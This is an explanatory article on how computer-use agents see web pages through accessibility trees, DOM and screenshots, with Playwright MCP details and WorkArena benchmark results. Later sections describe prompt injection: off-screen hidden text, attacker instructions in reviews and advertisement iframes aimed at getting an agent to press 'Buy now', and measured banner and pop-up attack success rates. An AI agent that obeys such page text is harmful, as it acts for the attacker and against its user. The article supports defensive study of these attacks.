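# Accessibility trees and DOM access for computer-use agents

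## How a web page reaches an agent

A computer-use agent is a program that uses a large language model to operate software on a person's behalf, for instance by filling in an expense form. Much of this work happens on websites, which the model can't access directly, so other code has to turn each page into input for it. That code can take a picture of the page, produce text from structures the browser already keeps, or do both. The text can come from the page's HTML (the markup in which authors write web pages), the DOM (Document Object Model, the browser's live tree of every element on the page) or the accessibility tree (a smaller tree that the browser builds for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users). The choice affects what the model can find on a page and which outsiders can add text to its input.

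### Observe, choose, execute

An agent works in a loop. It observes the page, chooses an action, executes it, and observes the page again to see what changed. The model only chooses the action. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, builds the model's view of the page and executes the action.

When the view is text, the harness writes out the tree as a page snapshot, with roughly one line per element. It also gives each element an identifier, which the model uses to act on that element. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, gives the example `click [1582]` from WebArena, a benchmark for web agents. The model outputs those characters, and the harness finds element 1582 and clicks it. When the view is a plain picture, there are no identifiers, so the model has to output the screen coordinates of the click. Grounding is researchers' term for turning the model's stated action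 into an operation on the right element. With a snapshot, the harness grounds the action by looking up the identifier, whereas a model working from a picture has to judge where the button is and may click in the wrong place.

Some harnesses are built into the browser, as in Perplexity's Comet, while others, such as the software framework Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. In both cases, the model outputs only text, which the harness must turn into actions on the page.

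### One page in three forms

Suppose a shop sells kettles from the page below. The listing omits the stylesheet and most of what a real shop would have.

```html
<title>Harbour Kettles</title>
<h1>Harbour Kettles</h1>
<input type="search" name="q" aria-label="Search products" autofocus>
<main>
  <h2>Steel kettle, 1.7 litres</h2>
  <p>£39.00</p>
  <form action="/buy" method="post">
    <input type="hidden" name="item" value="K17">
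    <input type="hidden" name="quantity" value="1">
    <button>Buy now</button>
  </form>
  <article>
    <h3>Review by Dana</h3>
    <p>Boils fast. The lid is stiff.</p>
  </article>
</main>
<iframe src="https://ads.example/slot4" title="Advertisement"></iframe>
<nav aria-label="Shop menu">
  <a href="/returns">Returns</a>
  <a href="/contact">Contact</a>
</nav>
```

An iframe is a page embedded inside another page. This one holds an advertisement from a different company's server. The advertisement is a single link, "Teapots, half price".

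The browser parses the HTML into the DOM, where the form becomes a node with two inputs and a button as its children. Scripts can add, delete or rewrite nodes while the page is open. On many real shopping sites, a script fetches the reviews after the page has loaded, so a harness that read only the HTML file from the server would miss them. The browser then combines the DOM with the stylesheet, works out the size and position of each element, and paints the result. A screenshot captures the part of the painted page that fits in the window.

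From the same DOM the browser builds the accessibility tree, which it hands to the operating system for screen readers to use. With identifiers from a harness added, the tree for the kettle page looks something like this (formats vary between tools):

```
ref_1   document "Harbour Kettles"
ref_2     heading "Harbour Kettles" level=1
ref_3     searchbox "Search products" focused
ref_4     main
ref_5       heading "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" level=2
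ref_6       paragraph: £39.00
ref_7       button "Buy now"
ref_8       article
ref_9         heading "Review by Dana" level=3
ref_10        paragraph: Boils fast. The lid is stiff.
ref_11    iframe "Advertisement"
ref_12      link "Teapots, half price"
ref_13    navigation "Shop menu"
ref_14      link "Returns"
ref_15      link "Contact"
```

The screenshot shows the shop's name across the top and, below it, an empty white box with a cursor in it. The kettle's name, the price, an orange "Buy now" button and Dana's review appear under the box, in that order. The stylesheet puts the advertisement in a column on the right. The screenshot ends at the bottom edge of the window, just below the review.

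An agent with the snapshot buys the kettle by outputting something like `click ref_7`, while a screenshot agent outputs a click at a point such as (412, 388). The menu is below the visible part of the page, so the screenshot agent has to scroll to find "Returns", but the other agent already has the link as ref_14. Only the snapshot contains the words "Search products". However, it doesn't include the orange button or the column that separates the advertisement from the shop's own content. Neither the snapshot nor the screenshot shows the quantity.

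The difference in size is much larger on real pages than here. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a text field in a form, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them nested containers and styling hooks. In the snapshot, the field took two entries, a heading with identifier 38 and a textbox with identifier 39. To fill it in, the model issued a "type" command with the number 39 and the text. *Accessibility Trees for AI Browsing* (Etienne, 2026) estimates that a snapshot is often a fifth to a tenth the size of the corresponding HTML, though this is a developer's rule of thumb, not based on measurements.

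A snapshot captures very little of some pages. Vardanyan points to Google Sheets, Figma and Canva, which draw most of their interface on a canvas, an element that holds a painted image. The browser has no separate nodes for the things painted there, so they are missing from both the DOM and the accessibility tree.

### How an element gets its role, name and state

*Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.1*, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), outlines how a browser builds the accessibility tree. The browser first includes the elements that HTML's own rules call for, then those with ARIA attributes, which a site's author uses to set or override roles, names and states in the tree. It removes hidden elements and everything inside them. It also removes elements that serve only for presentation, but generally keeps their text. Finally, it puts back anything a user can focus or operate,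 even if the author marked it as presentational.

Each node has a role, which is the type of thing it is. Most roles follow from the HTML tag, and W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings* lists the defaults: `button` gives the role button, `h2` gives a level 2 heading, and `a` gives a link if it has an address to go to. A `div`, the all-purpose container, gets the role "generic", which carries hardly any information. Developers often build buttons out of `div` elements and scripts, and they can use ARIA to give those elements the right role. If a developer writes `role="button"` on the `div`, the browser has to use that role in the tree. The element is still a `div` in the DOM and looks the same on the page.

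The name is the label that a screen reader would speak. For the "Buy now" button, it is the visible text. It can also come from text that isn't visible, such as an icon's text alternative or the `aria-label` on the kettle shop's search box.

States are the parts that change during use, such as whether a box is checked, a menu is expanded, or a field is focused. The browser tracks focus itself, but for a custom checkbox, the page's script has to update `aria-checked` at every click. If it doesn't, the tree holds the wrong value.

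Browsers do little to catch such errors. According to W3C's *Accessible Rich Internet Applications (WAI-ARIA) 1.3* (2026), the current draft of the ARIA standard, they do not verify that an element with the role of checkbox behaves like a checkbox. So for any control built by hand, an agent that uses the accessibility tree relies on the page's author to have described the role and most of the states correctly.

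The accessibility tree leaves out clutter from the DOM, but it can also contain the browser's own controls, such as the play button of an audio player. A page's author can also use the attribute `aria-owns` to give an element a different parent in the tree from the one it has in the DOM. W3C's description of the tree as a subset of the DOM is therefore only roughly right.

### What the tree leaves out and what it keeps

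A web page can hide content in several ways, which affect the screen and the accessibility tree differently. The table combines the exclusion rules in W3C's core mappings with the cases in W3C's *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree*.

| What the author does | In the screenshot | In the accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sets `display: none` in the stylesheet | No | No |
| Sets `visibility: hidden` in the stylesheet | No, but the space stays empty | No |
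| Adds the HTML attribute `hidden` | No | No |
| Adds `aria-hidden="true"` | Yes | No |
| Positions the element far outside the window | No | Yes |
| Places ordinary content further down the page | Only after scrolling | Yes |
| Uses `<input type="hidden">` | No | No |

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep an element permanently out of one view, as in two of the rows. They put `aria-hidden` on elements such as decorative icons, which would be distracting when read aloud. They also write text only for screen-reader users, and web.dev's *Hiding and updating content* gives the usual method, which shrinks the text to a single pixel and moves it 10,000 pixels to the left. Attackers can use the same method to give an agent text that its user never sees.

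Hidden content can still reach the accessibility tree. A heading with `display: none` has no node of its own, but another element can point to it with `aria-labelledby` and use its text as a name, which puts the hidden text in the tree. A text field inside an `aria-hidden` container should be left out of the tree, but a user can still reach it with the Tab key and type in it. W3C notes that some browsers keep such fields in the tree. Two harnesses on different browsers may therefore produce different snapshots of the same page.

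Hidden inputs, the last row of the table, matter most in practice. These are invisible form fields that sites use to send the server information the user doesn't need to see or edit. *&lt;input type="hidden"&gt; HTML attribute value*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers, gives the example of a form for editing a blog post. The user sees the post's title and text, a hidden field holds its number, and the browser sends all three when the user saves. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the HTML standard, has the browser go through the form's submittable elements in DOM order and create an entry for each one, whether or not it is visible, apart from certain exclusions such as fields without a name.

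When an agent clicks ref_7 on the kettle page, the browser sends `item=K17&quantity=1`, but neither value appears in the snapshot. If the shop had written 10 instead of 1, the snapshot and the screenshot would be unchanged, and the customer would get ten kettles. Only an agent with access to the HTML or the DOM could notice the difference before clicking. Iqbal uses the hidden input to argue that the accessibility tree does not always show what an element does.

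### Views made for other readers

Iqbal points out that agents reuse screenshots meant for people, a DOM meant for scripts and an accessibility tree meant for assistive technology. Etienne, who argues for the tree, says much the same of it, "We're just pointing it at a different consumer."

Reusing the accessibility tree saved a lot of work, but agents have different weaknesses from the people it was built for. In the ARIA draft, W3C acknowledges that an author can present different information to people who use assistive technology than to people who do not. It treats this as a privacy problem, since a site could use the difference to detect who uses a screen reader, and lists no new security considerations. That seems reasonable when the information is meant for people. But an agent may click "Buy now" with the user's saved card based on what is in the tree, and then a difference between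 the tree and the screen becomes a security problem too.

The main form of that problem is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it act for the text's author instead of its user. It works because the model receives both the user's request and the page's content as text, and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. On the kettle page, anyone with an account could have written a review. Web developers have long stripped code out of reviews before publishing them, to prevent an attack known as cross-site scripting. Iqbal points out that this does nothing against a review containing an instruction in plain English, which has no code to strip. Training models to resist such instructions helps but has not eliminated the problem, and OpenAI, in a statement that Iqbal quotes, considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

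The same-origin policy is a browser's strong defence against one party's content interfering with another's. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address, so `https://kettles.example` and `https://ads.example` are different origins. The policy stops scripts from one origin reading or changing another origin's content. A script inside the advertisement's iframe cannot read Dana's review or press "Buy now". But the policy only restricts scripts, and a harness is not a script on the page. Some harnesses copy both documents into one snapshot, as in the listing above, so the advertiser's text appears a few lines below the shop's button. The advertiser can then try to get the agent to press the button by putting an instruction in the advertisement.

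## Playwright's page snapshots and what an agent can do in one step

Playwright MCP is one of the harnesses that put a shop's page and an advertiser's frame into the same snapshot. Playwright is a Microsoft library for controlling browsers from code, and developers mostly use it to test websites. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way for a program to offer tools to a language model, so any assistant that supports it can open pages, click and type through Playwright's server. The server uses snapshots by default, though the model can also take a screenshot. The server also keeps cookies and logins between sessions, so when the agent clicks, it often acts as a logged-in user.

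### One step

Suppose the agent has just opened the kettle shop. The server returns a snapshot in which every node of the accessibility tree has an identifier, including headings and paragraphs. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, an identifier is the letter e and a number, with a prefix for anything inside an iframe. Part of the kettle page would look roughly like this:

```
- main [ref=e4]:
  - paragraph [ref=e6]: £39.00
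  - button "Buy now" [ref=e7]
- iframe "Advertisement" [ref=e11]:
  - link "Teapots, half price" [ref=f1e2]
- navigation "Shop menu" [ref=e13]:
  - link "Returns" [ref=e14]:
    - /url: /returns
```

The f1 in the advertisement's identifier stands for the first iframe. It lets the server send a click to the right document, and it is one of the few signs in the snapshot that the link isn't the shop's own. The last line is the "Returns" link's address. Playwright's *Snapshot testing* describes the full format, which also includes the current contents of text fields and marks which checkboxes are ticked.

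The model reads the snapshot and outputs a call such as `browser_click { target: "e7" }`. The server looks up e7 and finds the button in the live page. Before clicking, it scrolls the button into view if necessary and runs the checks listed in Playwright's *Auto-waiting*. The button must be visible and enabled, it must have kept the same position and size for two animation frames, and a click must land on the button and not on something in front of it. Then the server clicks and sends the model a response containing a new snapshot.

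The model can also describe the target, for example as `getByRole('button', { name: 'Buy now' })`, which avoids taking a snapshot of a familiar page. Playwright still recommends identifiers because each one points to an exact element in the latest snapshot.

### Ordering the kettle twice

Suppose a logged-in customer wants the kettle sent to a new address and wants the link to the shop's returns policy. Clicking "Buy now" opens a delivery page with four empty fields. The page also has a phone field with the customer's old number, a ticked gift-wrap box, and the final button, all below the bottom edge of the window.

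An agent with snapshots has the returns address from the start and doesn't need to open the link. It clicks "Buy now" and receives the whole delivery form:

```
- textbox "Full name" [ref=e4]
- textbox "Street" [ref=e6]
- textbox "Town" [ref=e8]
- textbox "Postcode" [ref=e10]
- textbox "Phone" [ref=e12]: 01632 960111
- checkbox "Add gift wrap, £4.00" [checked] [ref=e14]
- button "Place order" [ref=e16]
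```

It fills in the five text fields, unticks the box, checks the result in the next snapshot and clicks "Place order".

A screenshot agent starts with the top of the shop page. It scrolls down to find "Returns", then has to click it because the screenshot shows the link's text but not its address. It reads the address in the browser's address bar, if the harness captures that part of the window. Then it goes back, scrolls up and clicks "Buy now". On the delivery page, it fills in the four fields it can see, then scrolls down and finds the old phone number and the gift wrap. It corrects both and places the order.

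| | From snapshots | From screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with one action each | 8 | 19 |
| Calls with several actions where possible | 3 | 7 |
| Address of the "Returns" link | In the first view | After opening the link |
| Old phone number and gift wrap | On reaching the delivery page | After scrolling |
| Column that separates the advertisement | Not shown | In the first view |
| Hidden quantity | Not shown | Not shown |

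The screenshot agent uses four of the 11 extra actions in the first row to find the returns address and one to scroll down the form. It uses the other six to click into text fields and select the old phone number, steps that Playwright's typing tool makes unnecessary. It could avoid most of those clicks by pressing Tab to move between fields. The counts also assume that neither agent makes a mistake, and they don't measure how often real agents finish their tasks with each kind of view. The WorkArena tests in the next section address that question.

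With the `boxes` option, the server restores some of the missing layout by adding each element's position and size to the snapshot. A model could use these to work out that the advertisement has its own column. Text that a page's author has moved 10,000 pixels to the left would have a large negative coordinate, but the model or the harness would have to check for it. For things that are missing from the tree, such as shapes on a canvas, Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds tools that click at screen coordinates.

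### Filling and searching

The snapshot agent needed only three calls because it could handle the whole form at once. Playwright's *Forms* documents the tool for this, `browser_fill_form`, which takes a list of fields and sets text boxes, checkboxes, radio buttons, dropdown menus and sliders. Part of the call for the delivery page would be:

```
browser_fill_form { fields: [
  { name: "Street", target: "e6", type: "textbox", value: "4 Quay Lane" },
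  { name: "Phone", target: "e12", type: "textbox", value: "01632 960222" },
  { name: "Gift wrap", target: "e14", type: "checkbox", value: "false" }
] }
```

The developer can keep passwords in a separate file. The model then writes a placeholder, and the server replaces it with the real password just before typing it.

Vardanyan tested batching on a form with 28 fields, using GPT-5.1 and a browser agent built by Vardanyan's own company. Filling the fields one by one took 38 calls and 245 seconds, while filling them in batches took 10 calls and 105 seconds. Token use fell from 260,000 to 154,000 (tokens are the pieces of text providers use to measure and bill a model's input and output). The test covered only one form, but the shorter time is expected because the agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Batching is riskier when one field affects another. If choosing a country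 replaces the "Postcode" field with a "ZIP code" field, the rest of the batch may refer to an element that no longer exists.

Screenshot agents can batch actions too. In an OpenAI example, one call clicks a search field at (405, 157) and types "penguin" into it. But the model can only choose coordinates for things in its latest screenshot, so the customer's phone number would need another call.

An agent can also search a page with Playwright's `browser_find` tool, which takes a word or a pattern and returns the matching lines with a little context, including their identifiers and their place in the tree. On a page with hundreds of products, an agent could find the "Returns" link this way without reading the product list. A screenshot agent that controls the whole browser window can search with Ctrl+F, but it still has to look at the screen to locate the match.

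### What a script can do that a click cannot

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.4, describes three ways to connect a model to a browser. With OpenAI's built-in computer tool, the model receives screenshots and returns mouse and keyboard actions. Developers can also supply custom tools, such as Playwright MCP's, which the model calls like any other function. With code execution, the model writes short scripts and the harness runs them. OpenAI suggested scripts for work that needs loops, conditions or inspection of the DOM. In the newer version, OpenAI recommends code execution outright for GPT-6 Astra and keeps the computer tool as an alternative.

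A script's simplest advantage is that it can loop. To compare the prices of 40 kettles on 40 pages, an agent that clicks has to open and read each page in turn. A script can visit all 40 pages in one call and return a list of prices, so the model never has to read the pages.

Scripts also reach things that have no place on the screen or in the accessibility tree. Playwright MCP has a tool called `browser_evaluate`, which runs JavaScript inside the page. On the kettle page, the following call would return the hidden quantity:

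```
browser_evaluate {
  function: "() => document.querySelector('[name=quantity]').value"
}
```

An agent that ran this before clicking "Buy now" would notice if the shop had written 10 instead of 1. A script could also change the 1 to a 10, which clicking on this page cannot do.

A second tool, `browser_run_code_unsafe`, runs the model's code in Playwright's server, outside the page, where the same-origin policy doesn't apply. One example in Playwright's *Code Execution* reads the total from inside a payment iframe. Others read the clipboard, or give a website access to the user's location and then supply a false one. Playwright describes the tool as equivalent to remote code execution, meaning that whoever writes the code can do anything on the computer that the server can do. Playwright therefore advises developers to enable the tool only for clients they trust, but also lists it among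 the core tools that are always on. A developer who installs the server only to let an agent click and type should probably check which tools come with it.

In OpenAI's sample code for browsers, the model's scripts can use Playwright's browser and page objects, but OpenAI instructs the model to look at a screenshot before acting and again after a short group of actions. The agent therefore views the page through screenshots but can also read or change anything in the DOM. How an agent views a page and what it can do there are separate choices, so knowing that an agent "uses screenshots" isn't enough to tell what it can access. OpenAI tells developers to run the code in an isolated browser or virtual machine, with a list of permitted sites and actions.

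### The cost in tokens

Playwright rates token use as low for snapshots and high for screenshots, but gives no figures. Snapshots can still add up, because Playwright MCP adds a new one to the conversation after most actions. If each takes 10,000 tokens, as Vardanyan calculates, the conversation passes 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. The model processes the whole conversation again at every call, so its input for the task totals about 2.1 million tokens (10,000 for the first call, 20,000 for the second, and so on). Providers usually charge less for text they have already processed.

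Developers can shorten snapshots or discard old ones. Playwright lets the model request a single branch of the tree or limit its depth. Vardanyan's agent keeps only the latest snapshot and a summary of earlier steps, which held the input at about 12,600 tokens, compared with more than 43,000 for the full history after 15 actions. Vardanyan also had a smaller, cheaper model pick out the relevant parts of each snapshot, reducing it from 10,000 tokens to between 500 and 1,000. The main model then needed 34% more calls, partly because it sometimes had to request missing parts, but the total cost fell by 57%. Shortening does lose some useful information. A depth limit, for instance, could cut the ticked gift-wrap box from the delivery form.

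Another way to save tokens is to keep snapshots out of the conversation until the model asks for them. Playwright offers a command-line tool that saves each snapshot to a file and returns only a link. *Why CLI*, a lesson for a Playwright workshop, describes a test task in which the agent opens Playwright's website, searches for "locators" and takes screenshots of the documentation in four languages. TinyFish, a web-agent company, reports that the task took about 114,000 tokens through the MCP server and 27,000 through the command line, and credits the comparison to the Playwright team. The figures come from a video featuring Pavel Feldman, Playwright's creator, and notes on the video, *Playwright CLI vs MCP*, give the command-line figure as 26,800.

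That task suits the command line unusually well. The agent only had to save the pictures, but the MCP server also sent them to the model unnecessarily. The fourfold difference therefore includes tokens from images as well as snapshots, and it comes from one demonstration. It is good evidence that sending every result to the model is wasteful, but it doesn't show whether snapshots use fewer tokens than screenshots.

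Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make an agent faster. Slack's *Agentic Testing* reports that agents took about 5 to 8 minutes per run through the MCP server and about 9 to 11 minutes through the command line.

### Stale identifiers and covered elements

An identifier is valid only until the page changes. If the model uses one that has disappeared, the server returns an error and suggests taking a new snapshot. But an identifier can also be reused for a different element. In Playwright's example of a two-page sign-up form, e7 is the "Next" button on the first page and a newsletter checkbox on the second. Old snapshots stay in the conversation, so the model's input then contains both versions of e7. If the model relies on the older one and tries to click "Next" again, it subscribes the user to the newsletter, and the server doesn't report an error because e7 exists on the current page.

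Vardanyan deals with this by adding the snapshot's number to each identifier. Element 10 in the first snapshot is 1:10, and the harness refuses any action on 1:10 once there is a second snapshot. Long identifiers that never repeat would also work, but they use more tokens. Neither method stops a page from including text that imitates an identifier, an attack that a later section covers.

Screen coordinates also go stale, usually without raising an error. If a banner loads at the top of the kettle page and pushes everything down, a click at (412, 388) lands on whatever is now at that point.

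Screenshots have an advantage when one element covers another. If a cookie notice opens over the kettle page, a screenshot shows the notice in front of the shop, but a snapshot may list both without showing which is on top. Vardanyan warns that an agent may then try to click something in the background. In Playwright, an ordinary click on the covered "Buy now" button doesn't go through. The server detects that the notice would receive the click, waits for it to go away, and eventually reports a timeout, so the agent loses time but doesn't press the wrong thing. A script can bypass this check with a command, listed in Playwright's *Actions*, that sends the click event directly to the button.

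Playwright is less strict about typing. Before it fills in a text field, it checks that the field is visible, enabled and editable, but not that it is uncovered. It also counts a field as visible when it is behind a dialog or completely transparent. If the shop covers the delivery form with a warning that it doesn't deliver to that postcode, an agent can keep filling in the fields underneath. The warning's text may well be in the snapshot, but the agent can ignore it, whereas a person with a mouse would have to close the warning first.

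## The WorkArena tests of full HTML against the accessibility tree

Developers started shortening pages for agents because the models of 2023 couldn't fit full ones in their context windows. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, the HTML of a single page is between 40,000 and 500,000 tokens long. Many models can now process that much, so researchers at NEC tested whether shortening still helps. It helped most of the weaker models, but the strongest model finished nearly a quarter fewer tasks with shortened pages than with full HTML.

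### Why pages got shorter

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) collected more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, where the average page had 1,135 elements. They trained a small model to score every element against the task. A large model then received only the highest-scoring elements and their neighbours, in multiple-choice questions with up to five elements and the option "none". The chosen elements went into further rounds until one was left. On websites like those in its training data, the best version chose the right element 55% of the time. It finished only about 5% of tasks, because a task took seven actions on average and each one had to be right.

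*WebArena* (2023) let agents see a page as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and could limit any of these to the part visible in the window. According to *VisualWebArena* (2024), a later benchmark with visual tasks, WebArena's own agents mainly used the tree. Agents using the tree needed no extra model to select elements, and many later projects adopted it.

Some models can now take a million tokens, but most developers still shorten pages, partly to reduce cost and partly because they believe irrelevant material distracts the model. The NEC team set out to test that belief.

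### Same tasks, different views

In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) used the first level of WorkArena, which has 33 kinds of task, such as ordering an item or filtering a list. WorkArena runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests and records. The team ran ten variations of each, 330 tasks in all, and gave the agent 15 steps per task. The agent named its targets by identifier, and Playwright executed the actions.

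The agent received the accessibility tree, the tree with a screenshot, or the HTML. The HTML included layout information from the stylesheet, which a server's HTML file often lacks. For GPT-5.1, the tree averaged 6,720 input tokens per step and the HTML averaged 56,653. At $2 per million input tokens, 15 steps would cost about $0.20 with the tree and $1.70 with the HTML.

The table covers some of the models and shows the share of tasks each one completed. "High" and "low" refer to reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes out for itself before it answers.

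| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (low) | 49.1% | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (large thinking budget) | 45.5% | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 39.7% | 32.1% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 46.7% | 38.8% | No image input |
| gpt-oss-20b (high) | 46.4% | 27.6% | No image input |
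| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% | No image input |

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) tested other models on 330 tasks from the same level and reported a standard error of about 2.7 points for each score. Most of the gains from adding a screenshot are only a few points, so they could be due to chance. The gains of 14.6 points for Claude and 17.5 for GPT-5.1 are too large for chance to explain.

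Enomoto and colleagues used proprietary models to represent high capability and open models to represent low capability. The division is rough, since o3-mini is proprietary but did worse with HTML. Some differences between models also appeared only with HTML. With the tree, gpt-oss-20b did as well as Gemini, but with HTML it scored 29 points lower.

More reasoning increased the benefit of HTML for models that could already use it. GPT-5.1 scored 8.8 points higher with HTML than with the accessibility tree at low reasoning effort, and 17.5 points higher at high effort. gpt-oss-20b scored lower with HTML, and the gap grew from 1.8 points at low effort to 18.8 at high effort, mainly because the extra reasoning helped it much more with the tree.

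Some of HTML's advantage came from its notation. The tree was indented text, while the HTML had tags. When the researchers wrote the tree with tags as well, GPT-5.1's gain from HTML fell from 17.5 points to 13.3. When they wrote both as indented text, Gemini's gain fell from 11.2 points to 2.7, which could be chance. So the evidence that HTML's extra content helps is good for GPT-5.1 but weak for Gemini.

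### Which tasks gained and lost

The researchers reported how much each type of task contributed to the change in score. Converted into numbers of tasks, the net changes from tree to HTML were:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 (high) | gpt-oss-20b (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter a list | 60 | +39 | +29 | +3 |
| Sort a list | 60 | 0 | +22 | −7 |
| Read a chart | 40 | +5 | +10 | +1 |
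| Create a record in a form | 50 | +4 | −6 | −18 |
| Order from a catalogue | 90 | 0 | +2 | −37 |
| Search a knowledge base | 10 | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| Navigate a menu | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

List filters account for 39 of Claude's 48 extra tasks, so its improvement comes mostly from one part of ServiceNow's interface. Kerboua and colleagues had also found that agents using the tree struggled with sorting and filtering. Their agents failed at these tasks however much of the tree they received, which suggests that the tree lacked something the tasks required.

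In a follow-up, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), the NEC team looked for the page details that agents depend on. They took steps from successful runs, removed details from the page until the agent failed, and narrowed the removed details down to the few that mattered. Those details included a `value` attribute in 22% of 59 WorkArena cases, an `id` in 17% and a `class` in 10%. Ids and classes are names that developers give to elements for scripts and stylesheets, and the accessibility tree normally omits them. If a filter has several unlabelled dropdowns, an id may be the only text that distinguishes them. This could explain the gains on list filters, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

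### Covered buttons and invented identifiers

Enomoto and colleagues also counted grounding errors, which they defined as actions that Playwright rejected. Switching from the tree to HTML reduced these errors for GPT-5.1 and Gemini but increased them for gpt-oss-20b.

In one common error, the agent tried to click an element that was behind another. Every model tested made this error less often with HTML than with the accessibility tree, especially the stronger models. Unlike the tree, the HTML in these tests included `z-index`, a stylesheet value that helps determine how overlapping elements stack. The researchers think stronger models used it to avoid covered elements. They didn't check this by removing the `z-index` values, so other information in the HTML may have helped instead.

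The other important error was naming an element that didn't exist. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b did this far more often than with the accessibility tree, while GPT-5.1 did it about as often with either. Gemini with a small thinking budget also made many more of these errors with HTML, but a large budget prevented most of the increase. Weaker models seem to lose track of identifiers in a long page, and more reasoning can partly make up for it.

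These counts leave out actions that Playwright accepted but that were wrong for the task, such as sorting a list by the wrong column. They therefore explain only part of the difference in success.

### Adding earlier pages

In the main tests, the model saw only the current page. The researchers then added the trees from the previous four or nine steps, either in full or as diffs containing only the changes between steps. Adding this history raised the success rate in 26 of 27 comparisons across nine model settings, mostly by two to six percentage points. Gemini with a small thinking budget gained the most, from 28.5% to 39.4%. Agents with a history tended to repeat their previous action less often, which probably explains some of the improvement.

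Giving GPT-5.1 nine full trees raised its input from 6,720 to 39,011 tokens per step. Using diffs instead of full trees reduced this to 13,670, and GPT-5.1 at high effort completed 58.8% of tasks with either format. Diffs didn't work as well for every model, and Gemini with a small budget completed only 33.3% of tasks with them.

Diffs are short because most actions change very little. Kwon and Lee (2026) found in *Region4Web* that 53% of steps within a page in Mind2Web's recorded tasks neither added nor removed an element. Diffs look like an easy improvement for a harness that discards old snapshots to save tokens, as Vardanyan's does.

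### Other ways to shorten a page

The accessibility tree follows rules made for screen readers, so a method designed for agents might keep more of what they need. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) presents D2Snap, a program that shrinks the DOM itself. It merges nested containers, rewrites formatted text and tables in a compact notation, and drops the least informative sentences and attributes, but keeps the buttons and form fields.

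The researchers tested D2Snap by asking GPT-4o which elements to use at 52 points in real web tasks. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time with D2Snap's best settings, 65% with screenshots that had numbered boxes around the controls, and 38% with the DOM cut off after about 8,000 tokens. The difference between 73% and 65% is about four cases, so the test doesn't establish that D2Snap is better than labelled screenshots. It is much stronger evidence against cutting off the end of a page. D2Snap also can't read embedded pages from other origins, so it would omit the advertisement on the kettle page but might omit a payment form on another site.

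*Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model looks at a screenshot, chooses the next small step, and lists weighted keywords for the element it needs. The program compares them with the text and attributes of every interactive element and keeps the 20 best matches. When the researchers supplied the correct next step, a small model trained for the task chose the right element 88% of the time, compared with 47% from the full HTML.

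The filter helped much less on complete tasks on live websites. GPT-4o completed 42.1% with or without it, while GPT-4o-mini rose from 26.3% to 31.6% with it. Zhang and colleagues mention 30 tasks, but their percentages fit 19 tasks better. If there were 19, GPT-4o-mini completed one more task with the filter than without it.

FocusAgent, built by Kerboua and colleagues, shortens the accessibility tree further. A small model reads the numbered lines of the tree and chooses which to keep, with instructions to keep any line it is unsure about. With GPT-5-mini as the filter, GPT-4.1 completed 53.2% of the WorkArena tasks from trees that were 61% shorter, compared with 53.6% from full trees. The total cost fell by only 31%, because the small model still had to read the full tree. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 56.7% to 52.7% with a different filter, often failing because the filter had removed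 something it needed. Qwen3-235B, the weakest of the three, improved from 27.0% to 38.2% with GPT-5-mini as the filter. This fits the NEC result that weaker models benefit most from short pages.

*A11y-Compressor* (Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues, 2026) compresses the accessibility tree with fixed rules instead of a second model. It separates pop-ups from the background, removes duplicates, and groups elements by their place on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, it cut the input to the open model Qwen3-VL-32B to 22% of its original length and raised success from 15.6% to 20.7%. In one case, the agent with the ordinary tree kept trying to use a flight search form behind a privacy notice, while with the compressed tree it dealt with the notice first. But a version that only separated pop-ups from the background completed 13.4% of tasks, fewer than with the ordinary tree.

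Strong models can benefit from shorter trees too. Kwon and Lee's program divides the tree into regions, labels each with its purpose, and shows details only for the relevant ones. On WebArena, GPT-5.1's score rose from 45.2% to 47.5% with 30% fewer tokens. This doesn't contradict the NEC result for the same model, because Kwon and Lee compared their version with the original tree and didn't test full HTML. Their labels also add information that the original tree doesn't have.

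Shortening a page also takes time. In the follow-up by Enomoto and colleagues, a version of FocusAgent took 106 seconds to process one WorkArena page, and Prune4Web took 28. The researchers used a large model for both and made FocusAgent read HTML, so the original systems may be faster. They also wrote a filtering program specifically for WorkArena that ran in a tenth of a second. It cut the time per step from 66 seconds to 30, and the agent kept 84% of its original success rate.

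### Filtering out attack text

A filter that removes irrelevant lines may also remove an attacker's instructions. Kerboua and colleagues tested this on 114 WebArena tasks on a copy of Reddit, using three kinds of attack. Two, one in a banner and one in a pop-up, tried to send the agent to another website. The third, also in a banner, replaced the user's task with a similar one. For GPT-4.1, the table gives the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted), followed by the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

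| Attack | No defence | Warning in the instructions | Warning and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 51.8% | – / 50.9% | – / 51.8% |
| Banner | 32.4% / 34.8% | 32.1% / 39.2% | 0.9% / 42.1% |
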